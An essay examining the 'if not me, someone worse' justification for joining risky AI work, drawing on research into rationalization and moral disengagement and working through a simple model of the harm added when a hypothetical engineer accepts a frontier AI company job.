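# "If not me, someone worse": how to tell a reason from a rationalization when deciding on risky AI work

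## The claim and the two questions to ask of it

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his research on neural networks, the brain-inspired models behind today's AI systems. In May 2023 he left Google and began to warn the public about the technology he had helped build. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported the remark as regret for his life's work. But Hinton told Lazarus, who met him on the day the news broke, that he had no real regrets, and called the same thought "the standard excuse" (*The godfather of AI*, 2023).

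"If not me, someone worse" rests on a factual claim that people in many kinds of contested work make about themselves: if I decline, someone else will do the work with much the same or a worse result. This is a *replaceability claim*. It is a prediction about how the world would go without the speaker, so it can be true or false. It becomes a *replacement excuse* when a person uses it to permit herself an act that she would otherwise think wrong. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, use that term for the argument when people offer it to justify narrowly self-interested actions.

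At a conference in December 2025, the publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao asked Hinton whether he regretted having pushed humanity into a dangerous position. According to the transcript in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he replied that science would have waited a long time without Newton or Einstein, but that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two".

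That figure is an impression, and some of the history casts doubt on it. In the same conversation Hinton recalled that twenty or forty years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were working on such ideas, so each had a reasonable chance of finding a good one. Lazarus notes that Hinton also kept working on neural networks through the 1970s and 1980s, when the industry had largely abandoned them. Losing one of the most productive members of such a small field could plausibly have delayed it by more than a fortnight. Hinton may well know who was close behind him on each result, but he did not tell Zhao.

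Whether or not the estimate was right, by Hinton's own account it played no part in his decision to do the work. He distinguished guilty regret, which people feel about something they knew was wrong when they did it, from regret in hindsight, and said he felt only a little of the second. At the time he thought AI would be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks, and with the same knowledge he would do the same again. He told Fortune that researchers are driven by curiosity about the problem in front of them. He needed no excuse for the work while he thought it was mainly good. The thought that someone else would have done it became a comfort later, as he grew more pessimistic about the technology. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) reported that by November 2026 he was saying humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI.

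### Truth and motive

Hinton's case separates two questions that people usually treat as one: whether the claim is true, and whether it is what motivates the person who makes it. *Rationalization* is giving reasons for a conclusion reached because of something else, as when a person decides to do the work for the pay or because the problem interests her, but gives the claim as her reason.

A true claim can be an excuse. In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft on consumer choices, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) asked people in Germany to choose between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train ride for €110. The flight accounts for 180 kg of carbon dioxide and the train for 24 kg. Suppose a traveller thinks he ought not to fly but wants to keep the €25. He tells himself that the plane will leave anyway with somebody else in his seat, and he is right, because there is a waiting list.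 But he decided when he saw the price and would have booked the flight without a waiting list, so his claim, though true, played no part in his choice.

The claim is also true only of this one seat, and he needs it to be true of his habit of flying. Danzer and Holzmann point out that a fall in demand would reduce emissions over the longer run, which the excuse leaves out. So he can be right that someone else will take this seat and wrong that his habit makes no difference, and a person who has checked only the first claim may feel that he has checked both.

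But someone can believe a false claim in good faith. Imagine a security researcher who has written working code for an attack on a common program and would rather keep it private. She asks two rival teams about their plans, and both say they will post their own versions on Friday. She publishes hers on Thursday, together with a fix, because she thinks the attack will be public within a day whatever she does. Both teams are bluffing, so her claim is false and publishing does harm that would not otherwise have happened. She is mistaken, and perhaps careless, but she isn't making an excuse, because she asked the teams, had some reason to believe them, and would have kept the code private if they had answered differently.

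So exposing somebody's motive does not refute the claim. An employee who took a job for the money may still be right that the company would have filled the post with someone else by the end of the month. Employees are tempted at least as often to make the opposite error, which is to show that the company would have filled the post and then conclude that this is why they took it.

Motive matters even if the claim is true, for two reasons. One is that a person who needs a claim to be true is a poor judge of whether it is. The other is that facts about replacement change. If a rival firm closes or a profession begins to refuse a certain kind of work, someone who took the job because of the claim then has a reason to stop, while someone who took it for the salary will find another justification. An outsider can investigate whether the claim is true by asking who else applied for the job. Motive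 is harder to establish, and the person herself may not know it.

Neither answer settles whether the work is right. One can hold that some acts are wrong even when someone else is ready to do them, and on that view the claim can be true and sincerely held without justifying the work.

### Three lines of research

Much of the research on such justifications concerns what they do for the person who gives them. The oldest of the three lines of research comes from the study of juvenile crime. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) asked why young people break laws they believe in. They doubted the view, then common among sociologists, that delinquents invert the values of respectable society. They observed that many delinquents feel guilt or shame, admire honest people, and treat some victims, such as friends, as off limits. They conceded that much of the evidence about guilt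 was clinical or came from the impressions of people who dealt with young offenders. Norms have exceptions, such as the criminal-law defences of necessity and self-defence, and Sykes and Matza proposed that delinquents extend these exceptions to cover their own acts. A *neutralization technique* is a justification of this kind, one that lets people break a norm they still accept. Sykes and Matza argued that it can come before the act and make the act possible, whereas earlier writers had treated it as something people come up with afterwards. They said of one such justification that its validity did not concern them, only its "function of deflecting blame". Their theory can therefore help explain why someone gives a justification, but it can't show whether the justification is true.

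Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, started from self-condemnation instead of public norms. People keep to their standards largely because they expect to think badly of themselves if they don't. But Bandura (1999) argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* that these self-sanctions operate only when something activates them, and that people have many ways to switch them off while doing harm. He called this *moral disengagement*. People's standards need not change, so a person can sincerely believe that a kind of work is wrong while she does it. One way to disengage is to compare the harm with something worse. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Disengagement*, a glossary entry from the University of Texas, illustrates this with the line "My product kills people, but not as many as cigarettes do." The comparison may be accurate. "If not me, someone worse" makes the same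 kind of comparison, with an imagined successor in place of the cigarettes.

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the weakening of each person's sense of responsibility when others could act or are also taking part. The familiar case is a crowd of bystanders at an emergency, each waiting for another to help. Bandura adopted the idea in *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) as one of the ways people who do harm minimise their role. A replaceability claim invites it almost by definition, because the claim assumes that others are willing to take the speaker's place. Danzer and Holzmann add that the traveller usually can't be certain whether anyone would take his seat, and that this doubt diffuses responsibility further.

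Economists who study the replacement excuse call a person *pivotal* if her choice changes the outcome, given what everyone else does. The security researcher with the attack code was pivotal and did not know it. Whether someone is pivotal is a matter of fact, and her sense of responsibility may not match it. She may feel hardly responsible for a decisive choice because forty colleagues signed the same document, or feel crushing guilt over an outcome she could not have changed. The conference abstract *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, summarising earlier experiments, reports that people's use of the replacement argument depends strongly on their beliefs about being pivotal and on whether a social norm of moral conduct exists.

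### An engineer with an offer

In November 2026, Hinton described to Channel 4 News a choice that now faces many people in the field. They can work for a company that worries more about safety than its rivals do, hoping that it gets there first, or they can try to slow everything down. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, describes him as firmly in favour of slowing down. She also reports that he was not convinced by an argument she attributes to the AI company Anthropic, that it should press on in case China gets there first. That argument is a replaceability claim made on behalf of a company and, by extension, a country. Hinton had told Lazarus in 2023 that China would not pause if the West did. The two positions are consistent, since one can believe that prediction and still reject what others infer from it.

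A hypothetical engineer earns $180,000 a year. A *frontier AI company*, meaning one that trains the most capable AI models, offers her $600,000 a year, partly in equity. Her job would be to make training more efficient, so that the company gets more capable models from the same computing power. She thinks the race between such companies is dangerous, but she also says that if she declines, the company will hire someone who cares less about safety.

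For her sentence to hold, the company must be able to fill the post with someone about as capable, that person must care less about safety than she does, and her greater care must change something. The first condition has to be estimated, and the third is the easiest to overlook. The post exists to make training cheaper. If a cheaper method speeds up the race no matter who devises it, her concern for safety makes little difference to her main work. It might make a difference elsewhere, such as in meetings about whether to release a model, but then the case for taking the job rests on those meetings, and she should find out whether anyone would invite her to them.

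The facts so far don't establish why she wants the job. She may want it because of what a careless successor would do, because it pays an extra $420,000 a year, or because the problem is interesting. Very likely she has several reasons and could not say how much each one matters.

The offer could bias her judgement before she accepts it. Suppose she looks into the company's safety record, hoping it is good, and stops reading at the first reassuring document. That is *motivated reasoning*, gathering and weighing evidence in a way skewed by the conclusion one wants. She could do this without being dishonest. *Self-serving bias* is the more general tendency to judge facts or fairness in ways that benefit oneself. The equity could lead her to do this, because her wealth would rise with the company's value.

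Other pressures begin once she has the job. Her work would speed up a race she believes is dangerous, and the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs is called *cognitive dissonance*. She could relieve it by leaving, or by deciding that the race is less dangerous than she had thought. *Belief drift* is a gradual change of view, after joining an organization, towards what suits that organization. It can be hard to tell from learning, since insiders do find out things that outsiders don't know. She may also censor herself. Hinton said one of his reasons for leaving Google was that some self-censorship is inevitable in any organization, even if nobody tells you what to say. If her friends come to think the occupation itself is wrong, she will carry its *moral taint*, the stigma that outsiders attach to such work, and she may then prefer the company of colleagues who don't raise the subject.

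She can guard against this by writing down *tripwires* while she still holds her present views. A tripwire is an observation that obliges a person to reconsider or leave. Hers might be that the company releases a model without running a safety test it had promised, or that after a year she cannot name one decision that her concern for safety changed.

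## Decide what would make it a rationalization

The engineer should decide what would count as rationalizing before she examines her own case, because afterwards she could choose a definition that clears her. Philosophers and psychologists have defined it in several ways. Most agree that a rationalizer's stated reasons differ from what really moved her, but they disagree about whether she knows this and how much harm rationalizing does.

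### Stated reasons and real ones

Later philosophers have built on the account of this mismatch in *Rationalization and rationality* (Audi 1985). A person's *motivating reason* is the consideration for which she acts (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). The prospect of a careless successor may be a good reason for the engineer to take the job without being her motivating reason.

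She may also be sincere. Summers (2016), in *Rationalizing our Way into Moral Progress*, uses Audi's account to distinguish rationalization from lying by the speaker's sincerity. Her explanation can also be true. In *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc* (2016), Summers imagines a guest who abruptly leaves a party, saying he is going to see a friend. He is, but the friend is his drug dealer and he is an addict, which explains his departure much better. The engineer could truthfully say she took the job to keep a careless person out of it, even if "it more than tripled my salary" explained her decision better.

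A mismatch between stated and real reasons isn't always a fault. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *A Theory of Rationalization*, proposed that someone rationalizes a belief if she tries to justify it, comes to accept the justification as her grounds, and holds the belief because of something very different. That seems to cover an experienced nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse and points to his blood pressure, although it was his colour that alarmed her. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, exclude her case by requiring a *distorting factor*, such as self-interest, which makes a person favour a conclusion, has little bearing on whether it is true, and biases her search for justifications.

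Their main example is Dana, whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and wants to keep it. Walking away, she tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that a couple of last week's papers were wet, and that almost everyone keeps such mistakes. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen somebody else do this. Her wish to keep the money made her favour the conclusion that she could keep it and accept poor reasons for that conclusion.

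In the engineer's case, the conclusion is that she may take the job. One of her justifications is that someone worse would take it if she didn't, and the distorting factor could be the pay or the appeal of the problem.

### How far a wish can carry someone

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) found considerable evidence that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct justifications that seem reasonable. She proposed that wanting a conclusion has this effect by influencing how people retrieve, construct and evaluate beliefs.

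That limit is loose for replaceability claims. The company would choose someone else only if the engineer declined, so nobody can interview her replacement now, and almost any guess about his attitude to safety will sound reasonable. The limit would be tighter if the company had announced that it would leave the post empty unless she accepted.

Clever people can presumably construct more justifications, so it matters whether training in argument protects people from rationalizing. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and comparison groups, then asked them to endorse or reject general principles. Schwitzgebel and Ellis report that the order and framing of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers as much as the comparison groups, and that the philosophers were at least as likely to endorse principles that made their manipulated judgements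 look rational. In other research, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields. The link between moral opinions and behaviour was low to moderate in all three groups, so the ethicists seemed to rationalize neither more nor less than the others.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis acknowledge that these are a few studies from one laboratory. The philosophers in the first experiments were also defending judgements influenced by the order of the questions, not by the prospect of earning $420,000 a year. The results give the engineer no reason to think that being good at arguments protects her, but they don't show how strongly an offer like hers would bias her.

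### Whether the rationalizer knows

D'Cruz (2014), in *Rationalization as performative pretense*, argues that rationalizers know, in a way, that their reasons are inadequate. He uses a conversation from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father to look after his half-sisters and plans to give them £3,000. As he talks it over with his wife Fanny, he halves the sum, then considers paying the sisters' mother £100 a year instead, then decides on £50 now and then, and finally decides to offer only neighbourly kindnesses.

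Some of the couple's considerations are irrelevant, such as how cheaply the women will live. Others are relevant but get far too much weight, such as the interests of the Dashwoods' own son. Still others are hard to check, such as Fanny's remark that people with an annuity live for ever. "They would only hire someone worse" is also hard to check.

D'Cruz starts from the view, shared by most philosophers of belief, that nobody can consciously form a belief because of considerations she regards as irrelevant to its truth. The Dashwoods are intelligent enough to see how flimsy their case is, and readers blame them, which he thinks would make no sense if they were deluded. So he concludes that they are pretending. They act as if their reasons were sufficient, without attending to the fact that they are doing so. Such a pretence may collapse when the stakes rise or someone asks a hard question.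 For example, a student in D'Cruz's ethics class argued that vegetarianism was immoral because plant-eating animals would starve, and his pretence collapsed when a classmate asked whether he really thought so.

The argument from blame is weak. People blame a driver who fails to check his mirror and hits a cyclist he didn't know was there. D'Cruz himself calls the rationalizer's failing a kind of culpable negligence, and negligence doesn't require knowledge. But the student's case is familiar, and pretence may well describe the early stages of many rationalizations. D'Cruz adds that people can come to believe what they pretend, and worries that a chronic rationalizer without honest friends will end up deluded. If the engineer has told herself for a year that her successor would be careless, asking her whether she really thinks so may no longer reveal a rationalization.

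### Conclusions that come first

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argued that people usually construct their moral reasoning after reaching a judgement. In Haidt's best-known example, participants hear about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe how a participant might object that a child could have birth defects, be reminded of the contraception, try another objection, and finally say that she just knows it is wrong. They note that the results are controversial.

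If Haidt is right, it is unsurprising that the engineer made up her mind before she had arguments. The friend who recoiled from the offer and then found arguments about arms races probably did the same. But Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, replied that reasoning can sometimes interrupt automatic judgement, and that a quick judgement may come from earlier reflection. Someone who has thought about arms races for ten years may react to a job offer in a second, and that earlier thinking still counts as reasoning behind the reaction.

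The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is stricter about conclusions that come before the arguments. In his essay *The Bottom Line*, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and a clever arguer first writes down that it is in box B, then adds arguments for that conclusion. Yudkowsky argues that these additions can't make the conclusion any more reliable, because its reliability depends on what made the arguer write it. If the owner of box B paid him to write it, it is not evidence that the diamond is there.

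*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply, objects that people normally reach a conclusion by intuition, then look for reasoning that supports it, and then check that reasoning. Bias does its harm during the checking, when people stop too early with arguments they like or keep looking for a better one after the first has failed. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky is describing an arguer who can't change his conclusion, not someone who would really give hers up if the checking went badly. Whether anything could still change the engineer's conclusion matters more than when she reached it.

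### What people have said for it

Some philosophers and psychologists think rationalization benefits people. Summers lists two benefits. When a person gives a reason for what she did, even if it wasn't her real one, she endorses it as a good reason in general and so works out principles she can act on consistently. Giving a reason also makes her actions meaningful, and the reason can become true over time. Someone who gave up meat because his best friend did may say he did it for ethical reasons, and those may eventually become why he abstains. Likewise, the engineer who took the job for the money could become as careful as she had claimed to be. Summers concedes that the drawbacks may still outweigh the benefits, and here much of the harm would fall on other people, who would be relying on her to become that careful.

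*Stranger than Fiction* adds that badly grounded explanations at least start a conversation in which other people can correct them. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that rationalization undermines this kind of correction, because the real basis of the belief stays hidden. If a friend shows the engineer that the company has no other serious candidate, she will produce a new reason.

*Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) offers the most ambitious defence of rationalization. Cushman defines it as constructing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and asks why people then adopt them. In one experiment he cites, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had chosen one of two holiday destinations, and the participants came to like that destination more. Cushman argues that this apparent error can help people, because instinct, habit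 and social norms also guide behaviour and contain useful information that reasoning lacks. An infant pulls back from a drop by instinct, without any belief about heights. If she concludes from her own behaviour that heights are dangerous, she learns something true, even though that belief was not why she pulled back.

The journal printed 26 commentaries with the article. One argues that researchers have exaggerated the evidence for rationalization. Another discusses rationalization that comes before an action. Cushman's definition leaves this kind out, but any rationalizing the engineer does before she signs would be of this kind.

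Cushman claims only that rationalization is useful on average, and his argument depends on what produced the action. He accepts that if people's actions came only from sound reasoning or outright error, rationalizing would just spread the errors. An attraction to a job may contain information about its pay, status and pleasure, because instinct and habit lead people to pursue those things. It is hard to see how it could contain information about the company's second-choice candidate. So even if Cushman is right about rationalization in general, the engineer has no reason to trust it on this question.

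### What a motive does to an argument

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention the chemist who dreamed the structure of benzene. The dream didn't matter as long as he could defend the structure afterwards. But Schwitzgebel (2007), in *What is "Rationalization"?*, remarks that he is still rationalizing if his goals in giving a justification are wrong, however sound the justification is.

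But often there is no complete argument to inspect, and other people have to take the speaker's word that she looked into it. Then her motive affects how much her report should change their minds. To use invented numbers, suppose the engineer's brother thinks it 50% likely that the company would fill the post with someone less careful. If an impartial investigator would report this in 80% of the cases where it is true and 20% of those where it is false, her report should raise his estimate to 80%. If an investigator who wants the job would report it in 95% of the cases where it is true and 85% of those where it is false, her report should raise his estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%.

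So a motive can make a person's conclusion nearly worthless as evidence without counting against the claim. The brother should go back to roughly 50%, where he started, and it would be a mistake to drop to 20% because his sister had an interest in the answer. If she shows him a list of three qualified applicants, he can check for himself that they exist, whatever her salary is. But her salary could have affected what she left out, so he might ask whether any of them had already taken another job.

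In the comments under *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky says he was mainly writing about the evidence people should draw from their own conclusions, and did not mean to offer an all-purpose way to dismiss other people's arguments. A reader replied that, other things being equal, one should still trust a curious inquirer's conclusion more than a paid arguer's. Both are right, and the engineer has to apply the point to herself. Because she wants the job, her feeling that her claim is plausible is weaker evidence than the same feeling would be in someone with no stake in the answer.

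Someone can also start out biased, then happen on fully satisfactory grounds for their belief and come to hold it because of them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this *basis shifting*. The engineer might begin with an excuse, then see the company's hiring records and be convinced by them. But a person who has only found a better excuse will also say that the new grounds convinced them.

### Four marks and their innocent explanations

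Nobody can observe a distorting factor directly, but these accounts imply four signs that the engineer or a friend could observe, though none is proof. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also offer two tests to help diagnose rationalization, but say neither is necessary or sufficient. They hold that rationalization comes in degrees, so someone who is only slightly more confident than she should be hardly counts as rationalizing.

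*A conclusion that came before the reasons* is a sign of rationalization. Suppose the engineer tells her partner on Sunday that she is taking the job, and first mentions a careless successor on Tuesday, when a friend objects. She may have had a sound intuition and needed two days to put it into words. Schwitzgebel and Ellis allow that someone who is justifiably confident that it is wrong to kill a person for their organs may look for the argument afterwards. But the engineer's intuition deserves similar trust only if she has had a way to learn what such companies do when a candidate declines, for instance by hiring for one.

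Another mark of rationalization is that *the conclusion would survive the loss of the reasons*. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's first test is whether she would be about as confident without these justifications, either finding others or giving up on justifying herself. Suppose the recruiter tells her that the second-choice candidate has spent five years on safety research. She replies that she would at least learn how such companies work, and is as sure as before that she should accept. She may have had several good reasons all along, any of which was enough, but then she could probably have listed them before the recruiter called. If she does lose confidence, she may still have been rationalizing. Given the limit that Kunda described, even a strongly motivated person may have to give up her conclusion when she runs out of plausible things to say for it.

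In other cases, *people hold counter-evidence to a stricter standard*. D'Cruz reports psychologists' finding that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. The engineer might accept an anonymous post saying that the company has forty applicants for every job, then question the sample size of a survey that found such jobs stayed unfilled for eight months. But unequal scrutiny can be justified. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine an ice cream manufacturers' group publishing a study which finds that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to life. A sensible reader looks for a flaw and accepts fairly light evidence that she has found it, because she had good grounds for suspicion before she opened the study. The engineer would likewise need grounds for doubting the survey that don't depend on wanting the job. It can also be reasonable to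 demand more evidence for the answer that would do more damage if wrong, which in the engineer's case is usually the one that lets her accept the job.

Finally, *she would not accept the stated reason from someone else*. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's other test asks whether she would have found her justifications sufficient if she had no preference. She can't remove her preference, but she can consider a case where she has none, such as a former classmate who designs slot machines, thinks they ruin people, and says his employer would otherwise hire someone with fewer scruples. If the engineer finds his reason weak, she should ask why it seems better when she gives it. There may be a real difference. For example, she may have met the other candidate for her job, while he has never met his likely replacement. She has to be able to say what the difference is, and it should be one she would have thought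 important before the company made her an offer. Or she may be too hard on him. People tend to see more bias in others than in themselves, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that being quick to accuse others of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization for dismissing their views. In that case she should think better of the classmate's reason, and hers may stand.

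## Estimate whether someone else would do the work

Whether the company would fill the post without the engineer depends on the company, the other candidates and what those candidates would otherwise do. She can put rough numbers on most of this, but she can't learn it by examining her motives, however honestly she does so.

The simplest estimate subtracts the effect your replacement would have from the effect you would have. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declined, someone else might take the job and save nine. Sophie therefore makes a difference of one life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, somebody else will take it, so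 she makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. He thinks this unlikely, because she cares about emissions and the typical petroleum engineer does not.

In a footnote he concedes that replacement can be considerably more complex than this. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), the careers charity 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the simple version, which it had sometimes used as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, was misleading. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and the top candidate may be much better than the next one. The person who would have taken the job can also work elsewhere, which can reverse the answer.

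### The harm she adds by accepting

Suppose there is one other serious candidate, the runner-up. Over the next two years, the engineer would do harm H_m in the post or F_m in her next-best job. The runner-up would do harm H_s in the post or F_s in his next-best job. The subscript m stands for "me" and s for "substitute", and p is the chance that he fills the post if she declines.

If she accepts, she does H_m in the post and he does F_s elsewhere, so the total is H_m + F_s. If she declines, she does F_m. He then does H_s with probability p, and otherwise the post stays empty and he does F_s, so the expected total is F_m + pH_s + (1 − p)F_s. Subtracting this total from the one before it gives the harm she adds by accepting:

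(H_m − F_m) − p(H_s − F_s)

H_m − F_m is the extra harm she does by leaving her other job for this one. H_s − F_s is the harm she prevents by keeping the runner-up out of the post. She can count only the fraction p of that harm, because he might not have got the post even if she had turned it down.

Harm of this kind has no natural unit, so let H_m be 1. Suppose that her present job is harmless (F_m = 0), that the company has a 90% chance of filling the post without her (p = 0.9), and that the runner-up would do 20% more harm in it than she would (H_s = 1.2). If he would otherwise teach mathematics and do no harm (F_s = 0), accepting adds 1 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.08, so she lowers the total slightly. But if he would otherwise work for a rival AI company and do 0.8 there (F_s = 0.8), accepting adds 1 − 0.9 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.64, because two people would then be doing harmful work when there would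 probably have been only one if she had declined.

Her claim that "if I decline, they'll hire someone worse" is probably true in both cases. But it leaves out F_s, and in this example any F_s above about 0.09 makes accepting more harmful than declining. It would be enough for the runner-up to have a one-in-ten chance of joining a rival and doing as much harm there as she would do here.

Even if both alternatives are harmless, having a worse runner-up is also not enough to make accepting the less harmful choice when p is below 1. If the runner-up would do 5% more harm than she would and has a 90% chance of getting the post if she declines, the expected harm is 0.945 if she declines and 1 if she accepts. Accepting lowers the total only if H_s is greater than 1/p, so he must be more than 11% worse at p = 0.9 and more than twice as bad at p = 0.5.

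She could also use F_m to rationalize taking the job. Suppose she says that if she turns this company down, she'll go to another one and do 0.7 there. With F_s at 0.8, accepting now adds 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06, so taking the job appears slightly beneficial. This may be right as a comparison between two AI jobs, but she already has a harmless job and doesn't have to leave it.

### Finding evidence for each term

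To estimate p, she can ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire her, as 80,000 Hours recommends. She can also ask how long the post has been open, whether anybody turned down a similar offer in the past year, and what happened next. A delay in filling the post also lowers p. If the company would take eight months to find somebody else and she expects to stay for two years, the post would be filled for only sixteen of those twenty-four months, so p is at most two-thirds and the runner-up has to be more than 50% worse.

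The recruiter wants to hire her, so he will probably tell her that people with her skills are extremely rare. She should notice that this contradicts her own claim that someone else would do the work, because the company would have trouble replacing someone that rare.

H_s depends on both how good the runner-up is at the job and how careless he is. 80,000 Hours notes in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that an offer is some evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, which makes things worse if the work is harmful. If the runner-up is 10% less good at making training cheaper, and he can't do damage in the job through carelessness, H_s is 0.9. With p = 0.9 and F_s = 0, accepting the job then adds 0.19.

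So the replacement's carelessness has to add more harm than his lower skill prevents, and the job has to leave room for that carelessness to matter. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than whoever would have run them in his place. The engineer could follow his example only by doing her job badly on purpose, and she might not keep the job for long.

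Some of the evidence for F_s is public, because many engineers list their jobs online. If she can find out who reached the final round in earlier searches, perhaps through friends whom the company rejected, she can look up where those candidates went. If eight out of ten took similar jobs at rivals, and each did a harm of 1 there, F_s is 0.8. Ten acquaintances of acquaintances are a poor sample, but they may be enough, since even one in ten doing that harm would cancel her advantage of 0.08.

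The scarcity of the skill affects all of these terms. When few people can do the work, accepting the job is more harmful, because the company is less likely to fill the post otherwise, the runner-up is likely to be noticeably less capable, and rivals are eager to hire that person. When thousands of people could do the work about equally well, the post fills quickly, the replacement is nearly as productive, and many of the losing candidates end up in another field. A replaceability claim is therefore most plausible for people with common skills and least plausible for the star researchers whose decisions get the most attention.

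Pay is a rough guide to scarcity. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier AI companies as signs that they are short of talent. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company offering the engineer $600,000 presumably can't get someone just as good for half that. High pay could also mean that a few rich companies are bidding for the same people and merely moving them around. That might excuse someone who switches from one frontier company to another, but the engineer would be coming from outside those companies.

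MacAskill's account of pay is in tension with his conclusion. He says that morally controversial careers pay more because fewer people want them, and also that they are so competitive that someone else will always step in. Both can be true, since there may be more applicants than posts even after many people rule themselves out. But if an employer has to pay a premium because people object to the work, each further refusal adds to its costs.

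### Following the chain of vacancies

If the runner-up goes to a rival, he may take a job that a third person would have had, and that person then goes somewhere else. Nobody can trace this chain in each case. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* describes a shortcut from labour economics, which is to ask how many extra jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person offers to do that work.

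In the textbook model, an extra worker lowers wages slightly, so employers create some jobs and some other workers leave for another field. Each extra worker therefore adds between 0 and 1 jobs, depending on whether employers or other workers respond more strongly. The figure is close to 0 where the number of places is fixed, as with medical training in Britain. It is probably below 0.5 in banking and consultancy, where people can easily switch to something else. It may be close to 1 for a highly specialised employer that hires anyone who clears its bar. A comment on the blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown* gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets. These figures come from reasoning about the model, and 80,000 Hours found little useful empirical research on particular industries.

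Still, accepting the job does net harm across the whole range, even if the people the engineer pushes out of the field are each 20% more harmful than she is and go on to do harmless work. If her own work does 1 unit of harm and each newcomer adds 0.2 jobs, she pushes out 0.8 of a worker and adds 1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.04 units of harm. If each newcomer adds 0.8 jobs, she pushes out 0.2 of a worker and adds 1 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.76 units.

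To find out which end of the range she is near, she could ask whether her team has a fixed number of positions or hires everyone who passes the interviews. If the number is fixed, the team would give her place to someone else, but if it hires everyone who passes, it would be one person smaller without her, and p would be close to 0 however many people had applied.

80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That seems right when the estimated difference is small. Nobody can estimate a stranger's carelessness to within 20%, so a result of −0.08 is too uncertain to base a decision on. But some inputs matter much more than others. For example, an engineer who learns that the team would hire both her and the runner-up has most of what she needs for the estimate.

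### Replacing a company

"If we don't build it, a worse company will" is a claim about replacing a company rather than an employee, so hiring figures are no evidence for it. A company can have forty applicants for every post and still be the only organisation able to build its product, while two rivals might already match the products of a company that struggles to hire anybody.

Employees sometimes combine the two claims. The engineer might say that the company has to stay ahead of a less careful rival, and also that her own work does no harm because somebody else would do it just as well. But if she is that easy to replace, her joining doesn't help the company stay ahead. It helps only if she is hard to replace, and then she is also responsible for some of the acceleration that worries her.

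There is fairly good evidence that any single frontier company has close substitutes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same score, 53, though another Anthropic model scored 58. If one of the three companies had shut down that month, most of its customers could have bought something similar from the other two. It is harder to tell how much the closure would have delayed the next advance, because the scores measure released models, not what a company was about to discover.

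People also cite the companies slightly behind. An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that others can download and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

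Raschka measured a lag of about three months behind leaders who keep going, so we can't assume the world would reach the same point that soon if the leading companies stopped. Followers learn from leaders which approaches work, and they needn't repeat the attempts that failed. Epoch AI gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, and several other developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power for training. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers.

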